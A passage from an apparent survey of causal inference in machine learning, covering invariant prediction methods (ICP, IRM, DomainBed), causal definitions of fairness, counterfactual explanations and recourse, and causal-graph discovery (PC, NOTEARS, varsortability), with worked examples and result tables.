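This makes ICP conservative, and it can miss causes. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) describes a disease with two causes and two symptoms, and two sets of patients who differ only in the first cause. Every subset of features that includes the first cause passes, so ICP reports that cause and misses the second. A model that uses only the first cause then fails when the second changes. The paper adds that in practice ICP often returns no features.

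ICP also has to test every subset of the features, and 30 features have more than a billion subsets. It makes little sense for images, since no single pixel causes a photograph to show a cow. The relevant causes would be things like the animal's shape, which a program must first extract from the pixels. Researchers later took up this problem as causal representation learning.

### Invariant risk minimization

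Invariant risk minimization (IRM) was an attempt to bring the same idea to neural networks. It is connected to causal theory through Bottou, who co-wrote the IRM paper and had earlier led the study of Bing's auction. Jonas Peters, a coauthor of the Bing study, later developed ICP.

Arjovsky and colleagues imagine a program that learns to tell cows from camels. In its training photographs, most cows stand in green pastures and most camels in deserts, so it learns to recognize the landscape and fails on a cow at the beach. Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimization (ERM), minimizes the average error across all the pooled photographs, which favors this shortcut. But if 80% of the cows in one country's photographs stand on grass and 90% in another's, the difference shows that grass is an unreliable clue.

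IRM splits the model into a representation Φ, which extracts features from the input, and a classifier w, which makes a prediction from them. Writing Rₑ for the error in environment e, the objective is

minimize Σₑ Rₑ(w ∘ Φ), where w must be the best possible classifier on top of Φ in every environment

This is hard to compute, so the version that people run fixes w at 1 and adds a penalty:

Σₑ [ Rₑ(Φ) + λ × (slope of Rₑ(w·Φ) with respect to w, at w = 1)² ]

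The penalty measures whether multiplying all the model's outputs by a number slightly above or below 1 would reduce its error in any environment. If it would, the model relies on a feature whose relationship to the target differs between environments. λ sets the penalty's weight, and λ = 0 gives ordinary training.

In the lung example, suppose σ² is 10 at one hospital and 20 at another. The best multiplier for toxin exposure is exactly 1 at both, so a model that predicts from exposure alone needs no adjustment between them. The best multiplier for the test reading changes from 0.952 at the first hospital to 0.976 at the second.

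Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRM on Colored MNIST, which they made from a standard collection of handwritten digits. They labelled each image by whether its digit was below 5, then flipped a random quarter of the labels, which limited accuracy from the digit alone to 75%. They coloured the images red or green to match the label 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other and 10% in the test environment.

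| | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on images without colour | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible using only the digit | 75% | 75% |

Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) relied on colour and did far worse than guessing when the link between colour and label reversed. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) came within about six percentage points of the accuracy of a model trained without colour, even though its training did not identify colour as the unreliable feature.

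Causal inference influenced invariant risk minimization (IRM) at the level of concepts. Arjovsky and colleagues took the link between causes and stability from causal theory and used structural causal models (SCMs) to define the changes under which a model should still work. Running IRM requires no causal graph or do-calculus. They thought existing causal tools were too cumbersome for machine learning and doubted that people who classify images need a complete graph.

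### Proofs that IRM can fail

Arjovsky and colleagues proved that invariant risk minimization (IRM) finds stable predictors in linear models if the training environments are numerous and different enough. They could not extend the proof to nonlinear models such as neural networks, but hoped that two environments would often be enough.

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, found exactly how many training environments IRM needs in a simple linear model. Some features in the model relate to the label in the same way in every environment, while others relate to it differently from one environment to the next. IRM's best solution ignores these shifting features only if there are more training environments than shifting features. Otherwise, it uses some of them and has lower training error than the predictor IRM was meant to find.

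Suppose each photograph has a grass score and a fence score. In one country, cows average 2 for grass and 1 for fences. In another, they average 1 for grass and 2 for fences. Camels average the negatives of these scores, and the random variation is the same everywhere. Each score's average changes between countries, but the sum averages 3 for cows in both, so IRM treats it as a stable feature. In a third country, where cows stand on open beaches and average −1 on both scores, a model that uses the sum will misclassify many of them as camels. If the training data had included that country, no weighted sum of the two scores would have been equally reliable in all three.

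Colored MNIST has one shifting feature, colour, and two training environments, so it falls on the favourable side of this threshold. Real photographs have many different backgrounds, and researchers rarely have more than a few training environments.

Rosenfeld and colleagues also proved a more serious result for nonlinear models. They constructed a predictor that uses only stable features on inputs resembling the training data and all features on other inputs. This barely affects the penalty, because IRM computes it from the training data. In a sufficiently different environment, the predictor behaves like one from ordinary training, and if the shifting features' correlation with the label has reversed there, it gets almost every case wrong. The proof shows that such a predictor exists and scores well on IRM's objective, not that training will find it. Still, the result removes the theoretical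 reason to expect IRM to work in the situations it was designed for.

### DomainBed

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, two of IRM's four authors, introduced a broader, shared test called DomainBed in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020). It compares methods for domain generalization, which means training a model on data from several settings so that it works in one it has not seen. Earlier studies had used different datasets, networks and ways of choosing hyperparameters such as λ, so their results were hard to compare. DomainBed tested nine algorithms on seven datasets. Ordinary training, when carefully implemented, matched the best published results on every dataset, and no other algorithm consistently beat it.

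They also argued that a method is incomplete until its designers specify how to choose its hyperparameters. Real applications have no data from the new setting, so the obvious approach is to pick whatever does best on held-out data from the training settings. On Colored MNIST, that would favour ERM, with 87.4%, over IRM, with 70.8%. To choose correctly, someone would have to know in advance that the colours would reverse.

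Arjovsky and colleagues had suggested one reason why ordinary training might hold up so well. Their paper ends with a conversation between two imaginary students, who reason that people label photographs by looking at them, so the pixels cause the label. The way people judge a picture changes little from place to place, and ordinary training can learn that stable relationship from enough varied data. The researchers expected stability to matter more when the label comes from somewhere else, as when a program must predict a biopsy result from an X-ray.

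Five years after DomainBed, *Why Domain Generalization Fail?* (Vuong, Vo and colleagues, 2025) reported that methods based on invariance still did not consistently beat ERM under fair comparison. It also reported that methods that combine several models, or average one model's parameters from different points in its training, beat ERM by a large margin, though parameter averaging did not come from causal theory. The paper suggests that aligning representations across a few training settings can discard information the model would need in a new one, and that combining models helps to keep it.

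### Sixteen prediction tasks

DomainBed tested algorithms, which may fail to find the causes. In 2024 Nastl and Hardt tested the underlying idea more directly by choosing the causes themselves. They used 16 tasks with tabular data on subjects such as health, employment and voting, where each column has a clear meaning and researchers have studied what causes what.

They called a feature "causal" only if it almost certainly affects the target and it is hard to argue that the target affects it. A broader "arguably causal" group added features that plausibly affect the target, even if the target might also affect them. Where they could, they identified "anti-causal" features, which are effects of the target. For diabetes, the causal features included education and past smoking, the arguably causal group added obesity and diet, and the anti-causal features included high blood pressure and heart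 disease.

| Task | New setting | All features | Arguably causal | Causal | Anti-causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | Other racial groups | 25 | 17 | 4 | 6 |
| High income | New England | 23 | 15 | 4 | 3 |
| Unemployment | People without a high-school diploma | 26 | 21 | 11 | 3 |
| High blood pressure | Overweight or obese people | 18 | 14 | 5 | 2 |
| Death in hospital | Medicare patients | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 | – |

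For each group of features, the study trained many kinds of model, tuned them on data from the original setting and tested them in both settings. It trained about 42,000 models in total.

In all 16 tasks, models using all the features had the highest accuracy in both the original and the new setting, to within statistical error. Models using the arguably causal features came next, and models using only the causal features came last. In seven tasks, the causal models also lost significantly more accuracy in the new setting than models using all the features. They lost less only when predicting death in hospital, and they did so by predicting the more common outcome for nearly everyone.

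Adding anti-causal features to the causal ones improved accuracy in the new setting in all five tasks, although anti-causal features would be expected to carry the most risk. On their own, they were nearly useless in the original setting and did extremely badly in the new one in two of the five tasks. For unemployment, they included the number of weeks a person had worked in the past year, which is a consequence of unemployment but predicts it very well among people with or without a diploma.

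IRM and four similar methods were tried on the eight tasks that had enough training settings, and none of the methods beat an ordinary model trained on the arguably causal features. ICP found causes in only one of the six tasks it was run on. The older PC algorithm found causes in four of 14 tasks, but it listed weeks worked as a cause of unemployment.

A model that uses only five of 7,491 columns is at a great disadvantage in this comparison. In seven tasks, the causal models did little more than predict the more common answer, so those results are weak evidence about whether causal relationships are stable. The strict definition may also have left out real causes, in which case the guarantee doesn't apply. Nastl and Hardt checked for errors by moving single features in and out of the groups and by trying 500 random subsets in most tasks. They found one exception. When predicting whether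 pupils would answer a question correctly, some models did better without the skill that the question tested. That skill is about as clear a cause as any in the study, so the exception doesn't support the case for causal features.

They also doubt that the equation for the target stays the same from one setting to another. Smaller classes improved teaching in Tennessee but helped much less in California, and social scientists are used to such differences. If schooling raises income by different amounts in different regions, even a model built on the true causes will be wrong in a new region.

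### Large shifts and mild ones

Nastl and Hardt acknowledge that their study does not refute the guarantee, which concerns the worst case over arbitrarily large interventions. Moving from the rest of the United States to New England may change the features only slightly. In their simulations, causal features became the best choice only after a strong shift.

Strong shifts do occur. In one case, a hospital changed its record-keeping system in 2008, and models trained on its raw records from 2001 and 2002 became much less accurate. Models did much better when experts had first grouped the measurements into clinical concepts, which may be closer to the real causes. In another case, researchers wanted to predict which pneumonia patients were safe to treat at home. Patients with asthma had died less often than others, but only because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. A program that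 relied on this pattern would have sent some of the most vulnerable patients home. This second case concerns the effect of a treatment, so it supports causal inference in general more than it supports using causal features in prediction.

The two-cause, two-symptom example from Kostin and colleagues shows how large a shift has to be. Every variable has its own noise, with variance 1. At the new hospital, both causes and the first symptom shift upwards by t, while the second symptom keeps its old relationship to the disease. The average squared errors work out as follows:

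| Features used | t = 0 | t = 1 | t = 2 | t = 3 | t = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both causes | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Both causes and the stable symptom | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| All four features | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.78 | 1.33 | 3.11 |

Using only the causes beats using all the features once t exceeds about 2.4 standard deviations of the noise. It never beats using the causes and the stable symptom, which may help explain why anti-causal features were useful in Nastl and Hardt's tasks. But we cannot tell from the original hospitals' data which symptom will be stable.

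A few labelled cases from the new hospital can help choose between models. Kostin and colleagues studied linear models trained on plentiful data from the old setting, each using a different subset of features. They proved that a number of new cases proportional to 1/Δ is enough to choose between two such models whose errors in the new setting differ by Δ, as long as one model is close to the best possible and the number of new cases meets a minimum that grows with the number of features. Their procedure first discards models that do clearly worse than one trained only on the new cases. It then repeatedly combines the remaining models and drops any that are too far from the combination. Picking the model with the lowest error on the new cases can require a number proportional to 1/Δ². For a difference of 0.02, ignoring constants, that is 2,500 cases instead of 50.

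They also proved that no procedure can do fundamentally better. If the number of new cases is below some constant divided by Δ, any algorithm will, in some situations, have a substantial chance of falling short of the better model's accuracy by an amount proportional to Δ. Having a list that includes the right set of features doesn't help in these situations, because there is too little evidence to identify that set. Larger shifts make the choice easier. In the linear models they studied, an unstable predictor's error grows with the square of the shift, so tripling the shift cuts the number of cases needed to about a ninth.

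These theorems apply to any list of candidate models, however it was chosen, so they support causal methods less than they may seem to. Causal knowledge helps by making the list shorter. In simulations of the disease example with four or eight new cases, a short list based on the causal graph helped most at medium shifts. At small shifts, a list of every possible subset of features worked equally well, because using all the features was best. The full list also worked equally well at large shifts, because even a few cases were enough to rule out the bad models. On real gene-expression data, ICP's test rejected every subset, so the team kept all 512 on the list and used no causal knowledge.

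### What lasted

The companies with the strongest AI models reveal little about their training, so it is hard to be sure whether any leading model is trained with an invariance penalty. The detailed accounts that Meta and DeepSeek published in 2024 for Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 do not mention one. Given the test results, developers would have little reason to add one.

Testing models in settings they were not trained on has done better. DomainBed gave researchers a common way to do it, and Nastl and Hardt built partly on its code. IRM deserves some of the credit, since two of the people who wrote it also created DomainBed, but researchers had tested models on unfamiliar data long before IRM.

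The vocabulary has also survived. Researchers now routinely describe a model as relying on "spurious" features, such as the snow that led one program to mistake a husky for a wolf, or the rulers that appeared more often in photographs of malignant skin lesions. *A Causal Framework to Unify Common Domain Generalization Approaches* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) lists the pairs of names used for non-spurious and spurious features, including causal and non-causal, core and non-core, content and style, and stable and non-stable, of which only the first pair refers to causes.

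The word "spurious" has also moved away from its meaning in causal theory, where a correlation is spurious if neither variable causes the other. Arjovsky and colleagues used it for any correlation that we don't expect to last. Rosenfeld and colleagues avoided the word because a correlation between a label and a feature it causes is not spurious. By that standard, colour in Colored MNIST, the best-known "spurious" feature in this literature, is misnamed because the label causes it.

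## 2017 to 2026: causal definitions of fairness and explanation

A program can often predict well without any model of cause and effect, but a complaint of discrimination is a claim about causes. An applicant who says she was turned down because she is a woman means that she would have been accepted if she were a man. Causal theory therefore seemed very useful to researchers who wanted to define what makes an algorithm fair.

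Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) note in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* that work on causal fairness repeatedly uses the example of Berkeley's graduate admissions in the 1970s, when the university accepted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female ones. The gap vanished within departments. It arose overall because women applied more often to departments with few places. This resembles the kidney-stone table, but department lies on a path from sex to admission, which makes it more like the fever than the stone size. Whether to adjust for department depends on whether the university should be held responsible for what happens along that path, which is partly a moral question.

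### The same decision in another world

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, proposed that a decision about a person is fair if it would have been the same had the person belonged to another group, with everything that group membership affects changed accordingly. Let A be the protected attribute, such as race, X the other facts about the person, U the background factors in an SCM, and Ŷ the decision. The decision is counterfactually fair if

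P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

for every y and every other value a′. Checking this takes the three steps of Pearl's method for counterfactuals:

1. **Abduction.** Infer the person's background factors from what we know about them.
2. **Action.** Set A to a′.
3. **Prediction.** Recompute everything downstream of A, including the decision.

A decision that uses only inputs unaffected by A passes automatically. Hiding A from the program may not be enough, as Kusner and colleagues show with car insurance. Suppose aggressive drivers have more accidents and also like red cars, and that one racial group likes red cars for unrelated reasons. As an invented formula, let a driver's liking for red be X = U + 2A, where U is aggression and A is 1 for that group and 0 for everyone else. If two drivers both have X = 3 but only one is in the group, that driver has an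 aggression of 1 and the other has 3. An insurer that sees only X charges them the same, which overcharges the driver in the group. An insurer that also sees race can calculate U = X − 2A and charge for aggression alone.

Their main illustration uses a survey of 21,790 American law students. A school wants to predict applicants' first-year grades from their earlier grade-point average (GPA) and their score on the entrance exam, the LSAT. Kusner and colleagues thought that race and sex affected both, so no observed input was safe. They tried two ways around this. One model assumes that a hidden variable, knowledge, influences all the scores and is independent of race and sex, then estimates it for each student. The other gives each score its own equation, such as

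GPA = b + w_R × race + w_S × sex + ε

and predicts first-year grades from the leftover terms ε.

Suppose an applicant has a GPA of 3.3 and the equation predicts 3.0 for someone of her race and sex. Her leftover is the difference, 0.3. If the equation predicts 3.4 for a woman of another race, her GPA would have been 3.7 had she been of that race. Her leftover would still be 0.3, so a prediction based on it would not change.

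| Model | Inputs | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| Full | GPA, LSAT, race, sex | 0.873 |
| Unaware | GPA, LSAT | 0.894 |
| Fair, leftovers | ε for GPA and LSAT | 0.918 |
| Fair, knowledge | Estimated knowledge | 0.929 |

The fair models are slightly less accurate, but accuracy is measured against a grade that the researchers themselves considered biased. Their check on fairness is weaker evidence because it assumes that the knowledge model is true. They used that model to generate students of a different race or sex, and found that the full and unaware models' predictions changed when race changed. The check can't show that the knowledge model describes real students, and Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that such assumptions are generally unfalsifiable, even with experimental data on every variable.

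Formal causal inference clearly supplied the machinery for counterfactual fairness, which applies Pearl's three steps for computing counterfactuals to a structural causal model. However, a statistician could have subtracted group averages from test scores without such a model.

### A comparison with demographic parity

Demographic parity is a much simpler standard, which requires the same approval rate in every group. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argued that the causal definition adds almost nothing to it. Half of their argument takes one line. If a decision is counterfactually fair, and nothing affects both group membership and the decision, then

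P(Ŷ_a | A = a) = P(Ŷ_a′ | A = a) = P(Ŷ_a′ | A = a′)

The first equality is counterfactual fairness, averaged over everyone in group a. The second holds because, without confounding, the two groups have the same mix of background factors. The first and last terms are the two groups' observed approval rates, so those rates must be equal. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) proves the same result for the Berkeley graph and justifies the last step with rule 2, a rare use of the do-calculus in this literature.

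Demographic parity does not imply counterfactual fairness. Suppose a lender approves half of each group, but every applicant would have received the opposite decision in the other group. The approval rates are equal, yet every decision depends on group membership. Silva (2024), who coauthored the original definition of counterfactual fairness, makes this kind of objection in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*. Silva points out that parity belongs to the lowest of Pearl's three levels and counterfactual fairness to the highest, so for any decision rule with equal rates, some SCM that fits the data makes the rule unfair to individuals.

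Confounding can also make the two standards give different results. In *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions*, Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi (2020) imagine a system that fires 5.8% of teachers whose pupils started the year with low scores and 5.8% of those whose pupils started with high scores. But low-scoring pupils are concentrated in poor districts, where the system rarely fires anyone. Adjusting for district shows that the system would fire 13% of teachers if all their classes had started with low scores and 4.4% if all had started with high ones.

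Silva is right about the definitions, but Rosenblatt and Witter also compared three algorithms for counterfactual fairness with simple benchmarks, and two of the benchmarks were fairer, more accurate and faster on several datasets. Where confounding is not a concern, a company that replaced demographic parity with counterfactual fairness would gain a guarantee about individuals that it could not check.

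### Fair and unfair paths

Counterfactual fairness rules out every effect of sex, including any that runs through an applicant's choice of department. Path-specific versions let the analyst mark some paths as acceptable. At Berkeley, we could change the sex that the committee sees while leaving each applicant in the department she chose. Pearl calls the resulting change in admissions the natural direct effect. The effect that runs through department is the natural indirect effect. In symbols, the direct effect compares Ŷ(s′, D(s)) with Ŷ(s, D(s)), where D(s) is the department the applicant chooses when her sex is s.

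People can use a causal graph to specify exactly which paths they object to, but they have to decide on other grounds which paths are objectionable. They also can't always compute the effects along those paths from the available data. Makhlouf and colleagues examine nineteen causal definitions of fairness and report that such unidentifiable quantities significantly hinder their use. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) addresses this problem for a score that predicts reoffending. In its graph, birthplace confounds race and the score, and prior convictions mediate the effect of race on the score.

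### Whether sex or race can be a variable

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann object to the graphs themselves. A structural causal model (SCM) is modular, meaning that we can replace one equation without changing the others. In their example, we draw an arrow from "Catholic" to "attends Sunday Mass" and then set everyone's worship to Saturday services at a temple. The model leaves Catholicism and all its other effects unchanged. But Mass is part of what Catholicism is, so the intervention has changed the supposed cause.

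They think sex works the same way. The association of mathematics with men is part of what sex means socially, and it also explains why sex discrimination is a distinctive wrong. An admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes is irrational and perhaps unkind, but the rejections would resemble sex discrimination only if society already steered people towards different subjects and careers by their earlobes. On this view, a graph that isolates the "direct effect of sex" from these patterns leaves out what makes the effect objectionable.

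Kusner and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. They treat an intervention on race as shorthand for many smaller changes, each of which might be possible even if nobody could make them all at once. Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, gives a more practical reply. Researchers in one experiment sent employers similar résumés with names that sounded either Black or white, and the résumés with white-sounding names got 50% more calls for interviews. The experiment changed a signal of race rather than anyone's race, and Weinberger argues that this can reveal discrimination even if race is a social construction.

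Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, keep race as a cause but put it in a separate, higher-level model from the names, schools and family histories that constitute it. They compare this to a bird that pecks at red objects. We can say that red causes the pecking if every shade of red has about the same effect, even though nobody can make an object red without making it a particular shade. Similarly, we can say that race causes someone's treatment only if different ways of changing the underlying details would lead to about the same treatment. Mossé and colleagues accept that choosing which details to change involves moral judgment.

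These replies work well for the résumé experiment, since changing one name leaves society's ideas about race unchanged. They help much less with the law-school model, which has to calculate what a student's grades would have been had she lived as a member of another race. Weinberger says that someone who asks whether an employer discriminated last week is presumably not asking about such a life. Moving the student's family to another neighbourhood might alter her GPA by a very different amount than changing how teachers saw her, but the equation uses a single number, chosen by assumption.

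### What auditors and courts ask for

Makhlouf and colleagues wrote that researchers now widely accepted the need for causality in fairness, but common software offers fairness measures that do not require a causal graph. *Common fairness metrics*, part of the documentation for the free Python library Fairlearn, defines demographic parity. The library also offers equalized odds, which for a lender means that groups have equal approval rates among people who would repay and equal rates among people who would not. *About Algorithmic Fairness*, the guide to the investment firm Fidelity's library, lists similar measures. IBM's AI Fairness 360 (AIF360) includes differences and ratios of approval rates, and differences in error rates. An analyst can calculate all of these from a table of groups, decisions and outcomes.

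Auditors often need no causal model. New York City's law on automated hiring tools, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, requires a yearly audit that divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. American federal guidelines from 1978 use the same ratio and generally treat anything under 0.8 as a warning sign. In April 2025 a presidential order directed federal agencies to give low priority to cases based on unequal outcomes alone, but it did not replace the ratio with a causal measure.

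American courts ask a causal question when someone alleges deliberate discrimination. In a 2020 ruling that Mossé and colleagues quote, the Supreme Court described a test in which judges "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes". Lawyers used this test, which resembles the do-operator, long before Pearl, and the Court called it traditional. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann add that federal employment law forbids making sex a "motivating factor" even alongside other factors, so Pearl's direct effect is at best an incomplete account of the law.

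None of this practice earns even the grade of concept, because the group measures do not use causal theory and the legal test predates it. Some newer auditing research also avoids SCMs. *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* (2026) checks credit decisions by matching each applicant with a financially similar person from another group, and states that the matches are not causal counterfactuals.

### Counterfactual explanations without a causal model

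The word "counterfactual" became popular in research on explaining machine learning decisions, which took little else from causal theory. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed a way to tell people why a program had turned them down without describing how the program works. Each explanation names a small change, such as a higher exam score, that would have produced a different result. They thought such explanations could meet the aims of the GDPR, the European Union's data-protection law, which they read as not requiring companies to reveal a program's internal logic.

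To find the change, they search for an input x′ close to the person's real data x that gives the desired output y′:

minimize λ(f(x′) − y′)² + Σ_k |x_k − x′_k| / MAD_k

Here f is the trained model and MAD_k measures how much feature k typically varies between people. The search raises λ until the output is close enough to y′. The second term favours changing only a few features, which keeps the explanation short. The team noted that researchers already used almost the same search to find tiny changes that fool image classifiers.

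Wachter and colleagues tested their method on the law-school data. For one Black student with a GPA of 3.3 and an LSAT score of 28, the nearest student with an average predicted grade was white and had an LSAT score of 33.5. The GPA stayed at 3.3, whereas in the SCM from *Counterfactual Fairness* a change of race would have altered it. Chris Russell co-wrote both papers, so the omission of a causal model was deliberate. Wachter and colleagues explain that accurate causal models are hard to build and to convey to the public, and that people may only want to check their records for mistakes. Such a check doesn't require an SCM, since correcting a mistyped salary does not change anyone's savings. The influence of formal causal inference on this paper rates as a mention.

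Advice is different, because a person who acts on it changes the world and not just a row of data. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, consider a bank that approves a loan if

salary + 5 × bank balance ≥ $225,000

An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and a balance of $25,000 scores $200,000. If only one feature changes, she needs a salary of $100,000 or a balance of $30,000. But if people save 30% of any extra salary, a raise to $85,000 also lifts her balance to $28,000, which is just enough. Advising her to reach $100,000 therefore overstates the raise she needs by a factor of two and a half.

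The same advice fails if the features are linked differently. Suppose that better-paid jobs are in expensive cities, so each extra $10,000 of salary reduces her balance by $1,000. She follows the advice and takes a job at $100,000, but her balance falls to $22,500. Her score is then $212,500, and the bank turns her down again.

Karimi and colleagues fix this by searching over actions instead of inputs. They look for the cheapest intervention that changes the decision after its effects have spread through the SCM, which they calculate with the same three steps as counterfactual fairness. In the expensive-city example:

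1. **Abduction.** The equation is balance = U − 0.1 × salary, so her background term U is $25,000 + $7,500 = $32,500.
2. **Action.** Set her salary to s.
3. **Prediction.** Her balance becomes $32,500 − 0.1s and her score $162,500 + 0.5s, which reaches $225,000 only when s is $125,000.

The method therefore rules out the advice to earn $100,000. It compares a salary of $125,000 with adding $5,000 to her savings in her present job, and will probably recommend the savings. Karimi and colleagues also proved that, in general, advice based on the nearest input is guaranteed to work only if the features the person changes do not affect other features.

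They tested the method on public data about German borrowers. The nearest-input search recommended that one 32-year-old man wait six years, while their method recommended that he wait one year and borrow $800 less. For 50 rejected applicants, the nearest-input advice required 39% more effort on average with one type of model and 65% more with another. These figures depend on the team's own measure of effort and on a graph they assumed, with equations fitted to the data, and no applicant tried the advice.

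This influence reaches the machinery grade, but only in research. To use the method, a lender would need an SCM of its customers' finances, and a wrong arrow in that model could again produce bad advice. *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* (2020) addresses this problem by treating the true SCM as unknown and using a probabilistic approach to choose actions.

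## 2018 to 2026: learning causal graphs from data, and the benchmarks for it

Most uses of Pearl's theory start from a causal graph, which people usually draw by hand and may not know enough to draw correctly. Causal discovery is the attempt to infer the graph from data instead. If it worked reliably, a company could apply the theory to its own records without first asking an expert which variables affect which.

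### What three variables can reveal

Data on two variables usually can't determine which way an arrow points, as in the example of the grey printer icon. A third variable sometimes helps. Suppose X and Y are each directly linked to Z but not to each other, all the relationships are linear, and each link has a correlation of 0.6.

| Graph | Correlation of X and Y | Correlation with Z held fixed |
|---|---|---|
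| X → Z → Y | 0.36 | 0 |
| X ← Z ← Y | 0.36 | 0 |
| X ← Z → Y | 0.36 | 0 |
| X → Z ← Y | 0 | −0.56 |

In the last graph, X could be a flat battery, Y an empty tank and Z a car that won't start. Flat batteries and empty tanks are unrelated, but if a car won't start and its tank is full, a flat battery becomes the likely cause.

The first three graphs belong to the same Markov equivalence class, which means they imply the same independences. More data of this kind cannot distinguish them, even though setting X would change Y only in the first. Extra assumptions can make it possible to distinguish them. For example, if the equations are linear, the noise is not Gaussian and no common cause is missing, the data can identify the whole graph.

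The PC algorithm, named after Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour, extends this reasoning to many variables:

1. Join every pair of variables with a line.
2. Remove the line between any two variables that are independent, either outright or with some of their neighbours held fixed. Record which neighbours those were.
3. Wherever X and Y both join Z but not each other, point both arrows at Z, unless Z was among the variables that made X and Y independent.
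4. Orient any remaining line if the opposite direction would create a loop or a new collision.

PC assumes that the data include every common cause. It also assumes faithfulness, meaning that independences come from missing arrows and never from effects that cancel. If a drug lowers blood pressure by five points directly and raises it by five through weight gain, PC will wrongly conclude that the drug has no effect on blood pressure. Exact cancellation should be rare, but near-cancellation looks the same in a limited sample. A mistake in step 2 can also spread to later steps.

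Anyone who runs PC relies on theorems about d-separation, so its use counts as machinery.

### A smooth test for loops

Other methods score possible graphs by how well they fit the data and look for the best one. The number of possible graphs without loops grows from 25 with three variables to about four billion billion with ten. *DAGs with NO TEARS* (Zheng, Aragam and colleagues, 2018) introduced a way to avoid searching through them one by one.

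Let W be a table of numbers in which w_ij is the strength of the arrow from variable i to variable j, and let d be the number of variables. The graph has no loops exactly when

h(W) = tr(e^(W∘W)) − d = 0

Here W∘W squares each entry of W, so that positive and negative strengths can't cancel, and tr adds up the diagonal of a matrix. The exponential of a matrix A is I + A + A²/2! + A³/3! + …, and the diagonal of Aᵏ adds up all the routes that leave a variable and return to it after k arrows. If there are no loops, every term after I has a zero diagonal, so the trace of the exponential is tr(I) = d.

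If a graph has two variables, with an arrow of strength 1 from A to B and one of strength b from B to A, then h is 2cosh(b) − 2. This equals 0.255 when b is 0.5, 0.010 when b is 0.1, and zero when b is 0. Because h shrinks smoothly as b does, a computer can remove the loop gradually by following the slope of h downwards.

The method, NOTEARS, solves

minimize (1/2n) ‖X − XW‖² + λ Σ |w_ij|, subject to h(W) = 0

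where X now stands for the whole dataset of n rows. The first term is the squared error from predicting each variable from its supposed causes, and the second discourages unnecessary arrows. NOTEARS may stop at a graph that isn't the best one.

Deep-learning researchers already trained neural networks with gradient descent, so they could easily take up this approach to causal discovery. Zheng and colleagues said the program took about 50 lines of Python and required no background in graphical models. They hoped better optimization would advance graph learning as it had advanced neural networks. Many extensions followed, including some that replaced the linear equations with neural networks.

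Formal causal inference influenced NOTEARS at the level of concept. The method searches for the kind of graph that Pearl and Spirtes had studied, but its new part is linear algebra, and the calculation doesn't involve interventions.

### Sorting by variance

Researchers rarely know the true causal graph of a real system, so they mostly tested graph-learning methods on simulated data. Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald (2021), in *Beware of the Simulated DAG!*, found that in common simulations the variables' variance tended to increase from cause to effect, so sorting the variables by variance recovered much of the causal order.

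In a typical simulation, each variable combines variation from its causes with its own noise. If A → B → C, and every causal strength and noise variance is 1, the variances of A, B and C are 1, 2 and 3, so sorting the variables by variance recovers the causal order without any causal reasoning. Reisach and colleagues defined "varsortability" as the share of directed paths that lead from a lower-variance variable to a higher-variance one. Varsortability would be 0.5 by chance, but it averaged above 0.94 in their linear simulations, which used settings common in the literature, and above 0.71 in common nonlinear ones.

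They then wrote a deliberately naive program, sortnregress, which sorts the variables by variance and predicts each one from those before it, dropping weak links. On the raw simulated data, it did about as well as NOTEARS and its well-known successor GOLEM. After they rescaled every variable to a variance of 1, sortnregress did no better than a random order, and NOTEARS also did far worse. PC avoids this problem because changing the units doesn't affect its independence tests.

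NOTEARS fits graphs by least squares, so the direction of an arrow can depend on the units of measurement. Suppose A is a length in centimetres with variance 1, and B is A plus noise of variance 1, so that B has variance 2. The graph A → B leaves a total variance of 1 + 1 = 2 unexplained, while B → A leaves 2 + 0.5 = 2.5, so least squares correctly selects A → B. Recording A in millimetres changes the totals to 101 and 52, so least squares selects B → A instead.

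Sorting also helped in nonlinear simulations. The table shows the structural intervention distance, which counts the pairs of variables for which a graph gives the wrong effect of an intervention.

| Simulated graph | Sorted by variance | Random order |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly spread, about 1 arrow per variable | 7.7 | 27.9 |
| Evenly spread, about 4 arrows per variable | 25.2 | 63.1 |
| With hubs, about 1 arrow per variable | 1.9 | 22.3 |
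| With hubs, about 4 arrows per variable | 7.6 | 59.5 |

Using variance is legitimate when all the noise terms have the same variance, because a theorem then guarantees that the scale of the data identifies the graph. But someone with real data seldom has reason to believe that condition holds, and Reisach and colleagues measured a varsortability of only 0.57 on a real dataset of protein signals. Rescaling doesn't fully repair the simulations. In the chain above, the correlation between neighbours still rises from 0.71 to 0.82 along the causal order, and a program could exploit that too.

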